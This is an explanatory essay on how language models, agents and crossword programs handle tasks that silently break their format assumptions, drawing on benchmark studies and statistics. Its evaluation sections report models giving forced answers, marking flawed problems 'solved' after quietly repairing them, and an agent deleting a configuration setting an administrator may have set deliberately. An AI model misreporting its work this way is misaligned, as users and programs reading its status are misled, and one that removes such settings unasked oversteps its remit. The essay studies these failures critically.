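# Detecting when a task silently breaks its own format assumptions

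## What a silent format break is

A silent format break occurs when a task does not fit the format its solver assumes, and no error message or notice reveals the mismatch. Researchers study whether language models and agents detect these breaks or answer in the usual format anyway. A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It writes an answer by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text it predicts from. An agent is a language model that a surrounding program connects to tools, such as a computer's command line. The model writes an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the model reports that the task is done or runs out of turns.

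Almost everyone who does a crossword puts one letter in each square, but The New York Times publishes some puzzles in which a single square needs a group of letters or a whole word. *It's Time to Ruin Your Enviable Ignorance of Rebus Crossword Puzzles*, a post on the games blog Set Side B, describes one in which several squares each take the letters OO. The solver gets a hint but isn't told outright. A multiple-choice question can also lack a correct option. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) took mathematics questions with ten options and deleted the right one, leaving the other nine unchanged. A form can also require information that nobody has. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave models a support ticket for a phone call that no one had transcribed and a form with "customer sentiment" as a required field.

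In each case the solver relies on a rule about the shape of the task or its answer: one letter per square, a right option somewhere in the list, a known value for every box. Such a rule is a format assumption, and it is usually unstated. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study of command-line agents, ties these assumptions to the solver's method as well as to the task. An agent may save its results in the /workspace directory because such directories normally accept new files, though nothing in the instructions guarantees it. If the directory is read-only, the plan fails. An agent that saved its work elsewhere would not have met the problem, so the same task can break an assumption for one solver and not for another.

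The read-only directory is a loud break because trying to write to it produces an error. Singh and colleagues also built silent ones. In one task, the agent has to count the lines in some log files that contain words such as ERROR. The researchers stored the files in a different text encoding, so the usual search command ran normally and returned zero. Since zero is a legitimate count, nothing in the output showed that it was wrong. A break can also stay silent because of how answers are marked. The New York Times usually accepts the first letter of a longer entry in a crossword square, so a solver who writes a single O may finish the puzzle without learning that the square took two letters.

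Forms meant for computers make some of their assumptions explicit in a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields an output must have and the values each may take. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a developer guide to making a model's replies follow a schema, gives the example of a weather report in which the location is text, the unit is F or C, and the temperature is a number between −130 and 130. Every field is required. A developer who wants to allow for a missing unit has to add null, the standard marker for an empty value, to the permitted values. Null then serves as an escape value, which the model can use when it has nothing to report. "Insufficient evidence" can serve the same purpose in a list of moods. OpenAI warns that the model will always try to fit the schema and may invent content when the input is unrelated to the schema.

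### Broken formats and hard questions

When the format of a multiple-choice question is broken, none of the options is right, so even a better student could not pick the correct answer. From the outside, the student's answer looks like any other wrong answer. But a student who picks B when the answer is C has made an ordinary mistake, because the right option was on the page. A hard question also includes the right option, even if the student doesn't know which one it is.

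When a model picks one of the nine remaining options, a tester can't tell whether it failed to see that the list was broken or was never able to do the mathematics. Kim and Jung separate the two by asking each original question several times, keeping only those the model gets right in every run, and then checking what it does with those questions once the right option is gone. If ignorance explained the invalid picks, they should mostly vanish from this subset, but they are only slightly less common there. In results from October 2026, GPT-4.1-nano, a small older model, picked an invalid option in 52.2% of all cases and in 45.5% of cases where it had reliably known the answer. The two figures were 20.7% and 19.4% for Claude Sonnet 5, and 11.6% and 10.2% for GPT-5. The models had been instructed to abstain whenever no listed option was valid.

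The method is imperfect because a model can get a multiple-choice question right by choosing the least bad option, so a run of correct answers does not prove that it could have produced the answer without seeing the options. A few altered questions may also have kept a second defensible option, although the researchers tried to filter these out. Still, lack of knowledge seems to be a minor part of the explanation.

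An original question and its copy without the right option form a twin pair, which is two versions of one task that differ only by a change that breaks the format or premise of one of them. Yang and Wang (2026) built 30 such pairs of mechanics problems for *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*. One concerns a loaded beam on a bed that can push up on it but cannot pull it down. Under the given loads, the left end of the beam lifts by 3.49 mm. In the sound version, a gauge at that end reads 3.49 mm upward. In the flawed twin, it reads 2.84 mm downward, which is impossible for the beam described, and every other number is the same. The flawed twin breaks the basic format assumption that a problem set for solution has a solution.

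The sound twin shows whether the model can do the problem at all and whether it raises false alarms by flagging or rejecting a task that is in order. Without it, a system that rejected everything would get a perfect score. In Yang and Wang's tests of late September 2026, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 of the 30 flawed problems, but it also rejected 14 of the 30 sound ones. Its stated reason was always the difficulty of computing by hand, so none of its 10 rejections of flawed problems had anything to do with the flaw.

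### Breaks that arrive midway

A question with a missing option is broken before the solver begins, and the question itself contains everything needed to notice the problem. Other breaks appear partway through a task. In a task from Singh and colleagues, an agent turns a table of software releases into one file per release. They repeated the table's header line just before the third release, so the format holds for two rows and then fails. A script that skips only the first line produces an extra file for a release named "version", with no error.

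A solver in this position can compare new results with its earlier ones, which can help it notice a break. But its plan has worked so far, which gives it a reason to continue. Given these opposing effects, it isn't obvious in advance which kind of break should be easier to catch.

A break can also occur before it shows. Singh and colleagues alter the environment before the agent starts without telling the agent, which can find out only by acting. Unlike the flawed beam problem, their altered tasks can still be solved another way, so it makes sense to measure whether the agent still succeeds. The adaptation gap is the drop in success rate from the original tasks to the altered ones. In one set of 140 pairs, GPT-5.5 passed 97.0% of the original tasks and 74.5% of the altered ones, a gap of 22.5 percentage points.

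### What a system can do about a break

The worst response is usually a forced answer, which has the expected format even though no answer in that format is correct, such as "frustrated" for a caller nobody heard. But the model isn't always to blame. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting structured data from images, instructs models to fill a required field even when the image doesn't contain the value. If the schema supplies no default, the model must enter hash signs in a text field and the first listed value in a field with a fixed list. Readers may recognize the hash signs as a blank, but they can't distinguish the first listed value from a real finding. Some software goes further and uses constrained decoding, which blocks every token the schema doesn't permit as the model writes. If a required field then has a fixed list of values with no escape value, such as "unknown", the model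 can't fill it honestly.

A subtler failure is unreported repair, in which the system solves a corrected version of the task and reports the original as done. Three recent Anthropic models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject 12 of the 90 flawed problems that Yang and Wang gave them. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model stated the flaw, answered a repaired problem and still gave the status "solved". For the beam, the repair usually meant setting the gauge reading aside. This is reasonable, since gauges do misread, but the status was still wrong. An engineer who read the whole reply would see the repair, but a program that read only the status would miss it.

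The system can also abstain, with or without giving a reason. This is right when a wrong answer is worse than a missing one. Kim and Jung give 4 points for a correct choice, −1 for a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. A model whose chance of being right is *p* scores 4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1 points on average by choosing, so it should choose only if *p* is above one in five. If the right option has been deleted, *p* is zero and every choice loses a point. But abstaining is also correct on an intact question that the model has only a one-in-ten chance of getting right, so the user can't tell from an abstention without a reason whether the question was broken or too hard.

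A flag supplies the reason by stating that the task does not fit its format, in a place where the user or program will read it. The place matters. When given the untranscribed call, two of the Claude models in Usman's July 2026 tests gave honest explanations in prose, which a program expecting structured data treats as a crash. Claude Opus 4.8 instead returned a small structured record with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason, which a program can at least parse.

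Finally, the system can adapt by working out the real format and carrying on. In a crossword, this is plainly better than stopping to report that OO won't fit, because a correct answer exists in another format and the solver can check it against the crossing entries.

By contrast, if nobody asked a patient about allergies, the answer can't be worked out from the rest of the medical record. A plausible guess is worse than a gap because the next doctor can't tell it from a fact. HL7, which publishes standards for exchanging health records, has a set of codes for missing values. They distinguish a question nobody asked from one the patient declined to answer, and both from a value withheld for privacy. The December 2025 version of the list has 15 codes. Each code is both an escape value and a flag, because it records why the value is missing.

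The choice between adapting and flagging depends on whether a correct answer still exists, whether the solver can check it, and who relies on the old format or put it there. In one of Singh and colleagues' tasks, an agent has to repair a computer's package installer after the researchers added a setting that stops it from searching for packages. A successful run deleted the setting. That counts as good adaptation on a test machine, but on a company's server an administrator might have put the setting there on purpose, so the agent should ask first. Often the best response is to adapt and flag, by doing the work and stating what changed.

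### From evidence to report

A system that ends with a forced answer may have gone wrong at any of several points, and the remedy depends on which. Singh and colleagues label each turn of an agent's run by how far the agent has got in handling the change. The first four rows below follow their definitions but merge their first two labels (touching the altered component, and seeing output that exposes the change). The row for reporting is added here because their tasks are complete once the agent succeeds.

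| Stage | What has to happen | In the log-file task |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the evidence | Output that exposes the break reaches the system | The search returns zero |
| Recognising a mismatch | The system identifies the output as unexpected, with or without a cause | It remarks that the zeros are suspicious |
| Diagnosing the failed assumption | It identifies the changed condition well enough to guide a response | It inspects the bytes and finds the new encoding |
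| Revising the approach | It changes its method and gets past the obstacle | It decodes the files before counting |
| Reporting | It states the mismatch where the user or program will read it | It mentions the encoding next to the counts |

In one run of this task, GPT-5.4-mini treated the zeros as suspicious, inspected the bytes, decoded the files and got the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8. In another, GPT-5.5, the stronger model overall, also treated the zeros as suspicious, but it repeated the same kind of search, got zeros again and concluded that the words weren't there.

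Single runs are weak evidence, but the same split appears in the totals for that set of 140 pairs. GPT-5.5 recognised the change in 80.6% of runs and Grok-4.20 in 80.0%. GPT-5.5 then successfully revised its approach in 77.5% of runs, compared with only 47.1% for Grok-4.20. This difference would not show up in a test that recorded only recognition. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort, Grok-4.20 ran without extended reasoning, and the judge that assigned the labels was built on GPT-5.5. The labels also depend only on what a model writes and does, so a run with no remark about the zeros counts as unrecognised even if the model noticed them.

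Reporting can fail even when every earlier step succeeds. In the beam problem, models found the contradiction, worked around it and marked the problem solved. A useful report doesn't require a diagnosis. Even if a system has not found the encoding, flagging "these counts are all zero, which seems wrong" gives a person a reason to investigate.

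## Why a solver that assumes the format misses the break

A solver can weigh its evidence correctly and still miss a silent break if the break isn't among the explanations it considers. For example, a program that sorts customers' letters into English and French has no correct category for a letter in Finnish.

### When the list leaves out the break

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. Each candidate starts with a prior, its probability before the evidence arrives. The program multiplies each prior by the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that candidate were true. It then divides each product by the total of all the products to get the candidate's posterior, so that the posteriors add up to one.

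Say that English and French each have a prior of 0.5, and that the letter's spelling patterns have a likelihood of 10⁻⁹ under English and 10⁻¹¹ under French. Genuine letters in either language usually get about 10⁻⁴, so this one fits both badly. The posterior for English is

0.5 × 10⁻⁹ ÷ (0.5 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.5 × 10⁻¹¹) = 1 ÷ 1.01 ≈ 0.99.

The program is 99% confident in an answer that fits about 100,000 times worse than it should, because its confidence measures only how well English fits compared with French. If both likelihoods were a thousand times higher or lower, the confidence would still be 99%, since the division cancels any shared factor.

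Finnish had a prior of zero, so its posterior stays at zero however well it fits the letter. More evidence doesn't help. If a second letter from the same customer fits just as badly, English leads French by 10,000 to 1 and the program's confidence rises to 99.99%. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) describe the general result in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*: as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the candidates closest to the true source, even if they are far from it.

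Now add a third candidate, "neither", with a prior of one in a thousand and a likelihood of 10⁻⁴.

| Candidate | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.4995 | 10⁻⁹ | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.5% |
| French | 0.4995 | 10⁻¹¹ | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.005% |
| Neither | 0.001 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 99.5% |

The prior for "neither" hardly matters here. Even with a prior of five in a million, "neither" would be about as probable as English. Including it also does little harm when the format holds. For a genuine English letter with the usual likelihood of 10⁻⁴, the posterior for "neither" would be only 0.2%.

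The likelihood for "neither" is hard to set because it requires some description of what letters in unknown languages look like. Gelman and Shalizi raise this difficulty about any "none of the above" candidate, and add that including one would usually change the posterior a lot. In the letter example a rough estimate would be enough, because any likelihood above about 5 × 10⁻⁷ makes "neither" the most probable candidate.

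A language model doesn't apply Bayes' rule to a written list, and it can reply that a letter is in Finnish. Still, instructions can affect whether it considers a break. When Kim and Jung told Gemini 3.0 Flash only about the penalty for wrong answers, it picked an invalid option on 31.2% of the questions it had reliably solved before they deleted the right option. When they also told it to abstain if no listed option was valid, the rate fell to 9.1%. The drop is consistent with the model having given too little weight to the possibility that no option was valid, but the instruction may also have made abstaining look like the expected reply.

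### Checking the fit

Ranking candidates can't reveal a bad list, so a solver also needs to measure how well its best candidate fits in absolute terms. In *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), the statistician George Box separated these two jobs into estimation, which finds the best values within a model, and criticism, which checks whether the model is adequate. Box restates the argument in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (1982) and points out that the posterior can't give any information about adequacy.

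Box's check uses a model's predictions from before the data arrive. One of his examples has ten trials and a prior with an expected success rate of 20%, about as strong as if it were based on 20 earlier trials. These assumptions give a probability for every possible number of successes. The probability of exactly three is 17%, which is unremarkable. The probability of eight or more is about 0.13%, so eight successes would be a good reason to doubt the assumptions.

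You would not get this warning from the estimate alone. After eight successes in ten trials, the posterior mean is (4 + 8) ÷ (20 + 10) = 40%, which looks like a reasonable compromise between the 20% expected and the 80% observed.

A low probability is alarming only if genuine English pages of the same length usually have a higher one. Any particular page of English is extremely improbable because there are so many possible pages, so the letter's 10⁻⁹ means little without the usual 10⁻⁴ for comparison.

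Gelman and Shalizi recommend a related method, the posterior predictive check. The analyst fits a model to the data, uses the fitted model to simulate new datasets, and sees whether the real one resembles them. In an example from their work on American voting, the model assumed that income had the same effect on votes in every state. The researchers could see that this was wrong before they had a replacement for it, because graphs of the survey responses didn't match the fitted curves. A more flexible model later showed that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

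These checks have limits. An analyst who compares only averages will miss a problem in the extremes. Statisticians disagree about whether posterior predictive checks are too lenient. With enough data, almost any model fails some check, so the analyst has to look for failures that would affect the conclusion.

A simple check for a multiple-choice question is to work out the answer before reading the options. If the result is 42 and 42 is not an option, either the working or the list is wrong. A solver that reads the options first and picks the closest only ranks them against each other, so it can miss that none is correct.

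### What constrained decoding throws away

Suppose a model under constrained decoding must record a customer's mood after a call that nobody transcribed. It gives a probability of 0.90 to "no data", 0.05 to "satisfied", 0.03 to "neutral" and 0.02 to "not satisfied", but the schema permits only the last three. The software blocks "no data" and divides the other three probabilities by their total of 0.10, which gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

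This keeps the permitted answers in proportion, so "satisfied" is still two and a half times as likely as "not satisfied". *AdapTrack* (2025), a paper on constrained decoding, makes this property its formal goal. But the discarded 0.90 was the sign of a problem, and without it the output is exactly the same as that of a model that had read a full transcript and started with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

The software could keep the warning by recording how much probability it blocked and raising a flag when the amount is high. This would take little extra computation, since the blocking step already has the numbers. It would also raise false alarms, because the blocked probability may only have been on an opening like "The customer seems" or on a capital letter. It would miss some breaks too. Usman found that several open-weight models almost never used an escape value even when the decoder allowed it.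 If a model gives "no data" almost no probability, blocking that answer adds almost nothing to the recorded amount.

Most constrained decoding also works one token at a time, which can make things worse. If the example used "not recorded" instead of "no data", and each word were one token, the first word would be "not" with probability 0.92, because two of the answers begin with it. The software allows "not" because it is a legal start, but then blocks "recorded", leaving "satisfied" as the only legal second word.

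| Answer | Model's own probability | After rescaling whole answers | After blocking token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| not recorded | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| satisfied | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| neutral | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| not satisfied | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.92 |

The least likely permitted answer is now almost certain, and a missing transcript has become an unhappy customer.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same distortion with an example adapted from Park and others. A model writes strings of five binary digits, and all 32 strings are equally likely. The rules permit 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1. Rescaling the probabilities of whole strings gives each of the 17 permitted strings a probability of 1/17. When the software masks tokens one by one, the first digit is still 0 half the time, and every later digit must then be 0. As a result, 00000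 gets a probability of 1/2 and each of the other permitted strings gets 1/32.

To correct the distortion, the software would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, writing freely from there, would end with a permitted answer. For "not" in the mood example, that chance is 0.02 ÷ 0.92, which brings its weight back down to 0.02. Real tasks have too many possible continuations to calculate that chance exactly. Park and others proposed grammar-aligned decoding, which *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) describes as approaching the correct probabilities in the limit. Özgü and colleagues instead trained a small program to estimate the correction. In their tests of August 2026, it reduced the average discrepancy to between a quarter and a fifth of what plain masking produced, and took at most 1.25 times as long.

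Even a perfect correction would only bring the mood field back to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It would fix the relative odds of the permitted answers but still discard the 0.90. Constraints can help when the permitted set contains the right answer, especially with weak models. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* reports that the small Gemma-2-2B benefited more than Qwen-2.5-32B when the constraint matched the target.

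### When guessing pays

Scoring can push a solver towards a forced answer even when it has doubts and is free to abstain. The calculation behind Kim and Jung's one-in-five threshold works for any penalty. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *c* points and abstaining scores 0, answering earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only when

*p* > *c* ÷ (1 + *c*).

With a penalty of 1 the solver should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%.

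This is a version of a rule that C. K. Chow, who worked on pattern recognition, published in 1970. It is often written with a loss of 1 for an error and a smaller loss for declining to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a loss of 0.2 for declining, which means answering only when the probability of being correct is above 0.8. In points, that is a penalty of 4 for a wrong answer. The solver doesn't need an exact probability, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule for any number of classes, which is to decline if the probability of the most likely class is below the threshold.

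If *c* is zero, so is the threshold, and any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a major reason models keep making things up. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a benchmark, a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its doubt, so developers who choose models by these scores will tend to choose guessers. The argument doesn't measure how much of any particular model's guessing comes from this scoring.

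Their proof that abstaining is never the best choice assumes that some answer would earn the point. When the right option is missing, no answer does, so guessing and abstaining both score zero. A solver that can't detect which questions are broken therefore still does best by guessing on all of them.

A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026), adds an experiment in which four models answered 4,326 factual questions. The models were GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded. The researchers also tested a safeguard in which the model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. For GPT-5, the safeguard lowered the score from 0.49 to 0.42 when errors carried no penalty, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the researchers deducted 1 point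 per error on the same questions, the safeguard raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28.

The researchers then stated the scoring rule in the prompt. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

Chow's rule needs a reliable value of *p*, which a closed list of candidates doesn't provide. The letter-sorting program is 99% sure of English, so it will answer unless the penalty for an error exceeds 99 points. Once "neither" is on the list, its probability for English drops to 0.5%, and a penalty of a hundredth of a point is enough to make it abstain. Kim and Jung's results are consistent with this. They varied the penalty from half a point to 2 points, with 4 points for a right answer, which raises the threshold from 11% to 33%, but Gemini 3.0 Flash's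 rate of invalid choices on questions it had reliably solved stayed between 9.1% and 10.2%. The model may have been too confident in its choices for the penalty to matter, or it may have ignored the penalty.

All these schemes also give an abstention the same score with or without a reason, so a model trained on them has no incentive to flag what is wrong with the question.

### Adding up small oddities

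When a format changes partway through a stream of data, one record may not be enough to show it. Suppose 1% of the customer records a company imports normally have no postcode. The supplier then changes its export program, and the share rises to 20%. Blank postcodes are allowed, so no error appears. Each blank is weak evidence of the change, since some records had blanks before it.

E. S. Page's 1954 cumulative sum test adds this evidence up. A blank is 20 times as likely after the change as before it (0.20 ÷ 0.01), and a complete record is about 0.81 times as likely (0.80 ÷ 0.99). For each record, the test adds the natural logarithm of the matching ratio to a running total, which is about +3.0 for a blank and −0.21 for a complete record. It resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative. Otherwise, a long normal stretch would build up a large negative total that new evidence would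 first have to cancel. The test raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

With a threshold of 5, the alarm should take about 12 records after the change, because the total rises by an average of 0.20 × 3.0 − 0.80 × 0.21 ≈ 0.43 per record and 5 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 12. It can come sooner, because two blanks with no more than four complete records between them are enough to trigger it. When nothing has changed, the same pattern occurs by chance and causes a false alarm about once in 2,000 records. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but delay detection.

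| Threshold | Average records from change to alarm | Average records between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 5 | 100 |
| 5 | 12 | 2,000 |
| 8 | 19 | 45,000 |

With a threshold of 2.9, every blank sets off the alarm. Raising the threshold from 5 to 8 delays detection by about seven records but makes false alarms more than 20 times rarer, which is worthwhile unless each bad record does serious harm. Smaller changes take longer to detect. If blanks rise only to 5%, the test with a threshold of 5 needs about 93 records on average.

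Box similarly describes industrial quality control as a continuous check that the model of a properly running process still fits. A solver that judges each record separately has no such check, so the twentieth blank postcode seems as unremarkable as the first. An agent can write a short script to tally odd records, but it has to decide beforehand what makes a record odd.

Some breaks produce only one odd record, such as the repeated header line that Singh and colleagues put in a table of software releases. If that line added 3.0 to the total, it would not set off the alarm, and 15 normal rows would bring the total back to zero. To notice the break, a solver has to check the record itself, for instance by asking whether "version" is a plausible name for a release.

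### Changes that leave no trace

The running total moves only because blanks and complete records have different probabilities before and after the change. The average gain per record, 0.43 in the example, is the relative entropy between the new pattern and the old one. Gelman and Shalizi use the same quantity to measure how far a model is from the source of its data. As the two patterns become more similar, the gain shrinks and the delay grows. If blanks rose from 1% to only 1.5%, even a test designed for that change would gain about 0.001 per record and take thousands of records to reach an alarm threshold of 5.

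If the change leaves every observation as likely as before, each likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the sum of the logarithms doesn't change. Equal likelihoods also cancel in Bayes' rule, so a solver that initially assigns a break a probability of one in a thousand will still assign it that probability after a million records.

Suppose half the patients in a medical trial take a drug and half take a placebo, and a column in the data records the drug as 1 and the placebo as 0. Then the supplier swaps the codes. The column is still half ones and half zeros in no particular order, so someone who watches only that column can never detect the swap. If the drug lowers blood pressure, someone who also watches blood pressure might detect it, because the patients marked 1 would now have the higher readings. If no other column is linked to the treatment, the swap can't be detected even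 by watching the whole file.

The remaining options are to be told that the format has changed or to probe for a change by running a check whose result would differ if it had. The supplier can announce the new codes, or an analyst can look up one patient whose treatment they already know, which is enough to show whether the codes have changed. Similarly, an agent whose search of some log files returns zero matches can search for a word it knows is there. If that search also returns zero, the problem is in the search.

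## Crossword programs and squares that hold several letters

Programs that solve crosswords usually assume that each square holds one letter, which is false in what fans call rebus puzzles, like the one with the OO squares. One program, Dr.Fill, competed unofficially against people almost every year from 2012 to 2021, so there is a long record of how a solver built on such assumptions performs on trick puzzles.

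### How Dr.Fill sets up a grid

Ginsberg's program Dr.Fill treats a crossword as a weighted constraint problem (*DR.FILL*, 2014). Such a problem has variables to fill in, rules that every solution must obey, and penalties for ranking the solutions that obey them. Each word slot in the crossword is a variable, and its possible values are strings of letters exactly as long as the slot. The rule is that crossing entries must agree on the letter they share.

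For each clue and candidate, the program estimates the probability that the candidate is the answer. It relies heavily on a database of 3.8 million old clues, along with dictionaries, a thesaurus and Wikipedia. The best grid is the legal one with the highest product of these probabilities. To find it, the program converts each probability *p* to a score of −log *p* and looks for the legal grid with the lowest total. With natural logarithms, a candidate with a probability of 0.5 scores 0.7, and one with a probability of one in a million scores 13.8.

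A dictionary doesn't contain every crossword answer. One 2010 tournament puzzle had the answer MMYY, for the date format on a credit card. A New York Times puzzle from the same year had SNOISSIWNOOW, which reads MOON MISSIONS when you turn the page upside down. Dr.Fill therefore allows any string of the right length, about 12 million for a five-letter slot, and penalizes the strange ones very heavily.

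Dr.Fill can always fill a grid legally, because even random letters obey the rule as long as each square holds only one. By contrast, a program that has to colour a map with too few colours fails visibly, reporting that there is no solution. A rebus puzzle never forces Dr.Fill into such a contradiction and only leaves it with a grid that scores badly. Limiting it to dictionary words would bring contradictions back, but a valid answer such as MMYY would then cause a false alarm.

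The search stops when a full minute or a full round brings no improvement, or when time runs out. None of these conditions depends on how bad the best grid is, so in Box's terms the search does estimation without criticism.

### TRIUMPH in six squares

*Cruciform* (Radev, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a paper on another crossword program, mentions a puzzle by Jeff Chen in which the letters PH share a single square. TRIUMPH then takes six squares and SOPHOCLES eight. Suppose the two words cross at the PH square and have the clues "Great victory" and "Author of Oedipus Rex".

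A program that allows one letter per square considers only six-letter strings for the first clue and eight-letter strings for the second. Both correct answers are longer, so the program in effect gives them a prior of zero. It might try WINNER and MENANDER, a Greek comic playwright, but they disagree on the shared square and clash with the other crossing words. If the program has solved those other words, it has TRIUM_ in one slot and SO_OCLES in the other. No six-letter English word begins with TRIUM, but the program can still put any letter in the gap. P, for example, gives TRIUMP and SOPOCLES. As with the single O, The New York Times might accept this grid.

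The entries' probabilities show that something is wrong. If one answer in 100 is missing from the program's word lists, and every string of the right length is then equally likely, TRIUMP has a probability of 0.01 × 26⁻⁶ and SOPOCLES has a probability of 0.01 × 26⁻⁸. The negative natural logs of these probabilities are about 24 and 31, while a good answer to an ordinary clue might have a value of 1 or 2. Two very improbable entries that cross strongly suggest that the problem is in the square where they meet.

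The program can also consider the hypothesis that a square holds several letters, with a penalty because this is rare. If one puzzle in 100 is a rebus, the special square could be any of 200, and it could hold any of the 676 pairs of letters, then the penalty is −log(1/100 × 1/200 × 1/676), or about 16. TRIUMPH and SOPHOCLES then become candidates, with probabilities of, say, 0.2 and 0.8.

| | One letter per square | PH in the shared square |
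|---|---|---|
| "Great victory" | TRIUMP: 24 | TRIUMPH: 2 |
| "Author of Oedipus Rex" | SOPOCLES: 31 | SOPHOCLES: 0 |
| Penalty | 0 | 16 |
| Total cost | 55 | 18 |

The rebus wins easily, although the odds against it were more than 13 million to one at the start.

Real grids are often less clear, because the program can compromise by replacing some correct crossing words with weaker ones until the whole corner consists of real words. If that corner has a penalty of 15, the program chooses it over the rebus, which has a penalty of 18. But rebus puzzles often repeat their trick. Once the program has counted the penalty for a PH puzzle, a second PH square adds only about 5 for its position and 2 for its two words. Two compromises would total 30, compared with 25 for two PH squares, so the program chooses the rebus.

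Human solvers also look for a pattern across squares. Crossword Fiend's *Sunday, September 14, 2025* (2025), a puzzle review, covers a grid with drinks hidden in single squares, such as the RUM shared by INSTRUMENTAL and TRUMAN. Each square has different letters, so finding one doesn't reveal the next, but knowing they are all drinks narrows the choice. The reviewer writes that solving a rebus depends mostly on how quickly you notice that it is one and how directly the clue for the shorter crossing word helps you find the square.

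A check for rebus squares in Dr.Fill would work best on a nearly finished grid, because the strongest evidence appears late. Ginsberg argues that a slot whose candidates all score badly should wait until the crossing words have supplied some letters, which is sensible for answers like MMYY. After a mistake, the program also tends to move to another part of the grid, so most of the resulting penalty appears near the end, when only the awkward slots remain.

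Even a program with such a check would make assumptions about format. NYXCrossword's *0111-26 NY Times Crossword 11 Jan 26, Sunday* (2026) explains a puzzle in which the Greek letter Φ stands for PHI in one direction and for both I and O in the other. A program that allowed several letters per square but required them to be the same in both directions would fail on it.

### Dr.Fill's record on trick puzzles

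Dr.Fill has a module for identifying rebus puzzles, but Ginsberg gives no results for it. He reports that the program often struggles with the Thursday and Sunday puzzles in The New York Times, which frequently have a trick.

Dr.Fill's worst reported failure is on "Takeaway", a Sunday puzzle that Ginsberg himself constructed in 2009. Asterisks replace a letter in each clue, and the solver has to drop that letter from the answer, rather than fit several letters into one square as in a rebus. The clue "Twinkl*" leads to GLEAM, which loses its E and becomes GLAM. Every entry works this way, so Dr.Fill had no normal answers to start from. The entries are all real words, so an alarm that looked for nonwords like TRIUMP would have missed the trick. The sign of trouble was that the words didn't match their clues.

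INDY Week, a North Carolina newspaper, reported that the program did badly on two more trick puzzles at the 2012 American Crossword Puzzle Tournament. One reversed the words in alternate rows, and the other had answers that turned diagonally wherever they contained the letters ANT. Both puzzles came with written hints that people could use, but a program that can't interpret the hints still gets no warning that the format has changed.

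Dr.Fill placed 141st that year. *Automated Crossword Solving* (Wallace, Tomlin and colleagues, 2022) reports that it rose to 11th by 2017, fell to 78th in 2018 and was 14th in 2019. These placings poorly measure how well it handled tricks, because the puzzles and competitors change every year and the scoring rewards speed. In 2021, a version using a new clue-answering system from Berkeley scored 12,825 points, while the best of 1,033 human competitors scored 12,810. The program made three mistakes, although some people made none.

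A solver can do well without noticing the trick, as Dr.Fill did on one of the 2021 puzzles. The answer to "crazed" was MANNEQUIN and the answer to "deduce" was FUR, because "mannequin fur" sounds like "manic, infer". Ginsberg told Science Friday, in *This Computer Won The 2021 American Crossword Puzzle Tournament* (2021), that Dr.Fill had no idea what was going on. It still made only one mistake, because it could work out the letters from the down clues. Those letters were correct, so this was not a forced answer, but someone who saw only the finished grid might have thought that the program understood the trick.

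### The Berkeley Crossword Solver

Wallace and colleagues then built a complete program, the Berkeley Crossword Solver, with no special handling of themes. A neural network ranks about 438,000 known answers for each clue. A second stage combines these rankings with the crossing letters, and a third tries changing one or two doubtful letters at a time. The program also reserves some probability for answers missing from its list. This works like the "neither" candidate in the letter-sorting example, but it covers only unknown words, not squares with several letters.

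The program solved 81.7% of 234 New York Times puzzles from 2021 perfectly, compared with 70.5% for Dr.Fill. It got 99.7% of all letters right. The letter score is much higher because a daily puzzle has nearly 200 letters, so one wrong square hardly changes it. The researchers blamed unusual themes for the errors in 21 of the 43 puzzles with at least one error, including a puzzle that put four characters in a square.

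On puzzles without special themes, the share of perfect solutions rose to 89.5%. This comparison doesn't isolate rebus squares, because the researchers also counted puzzles with circled letters as themed, and those often still have one letter per square.

The results by weekday need similar care. The New York Times makes its clues harder from Monday to Saturday, so a low score on Thursday might come from the clues or from a trick. Radev and colleagues published these figures for Cruciform, an earlier program modelled partly on Dr.Fill:

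| Correct squares | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | 98.3% | 94.8% | 89.5% | 72.9% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 83.0% |
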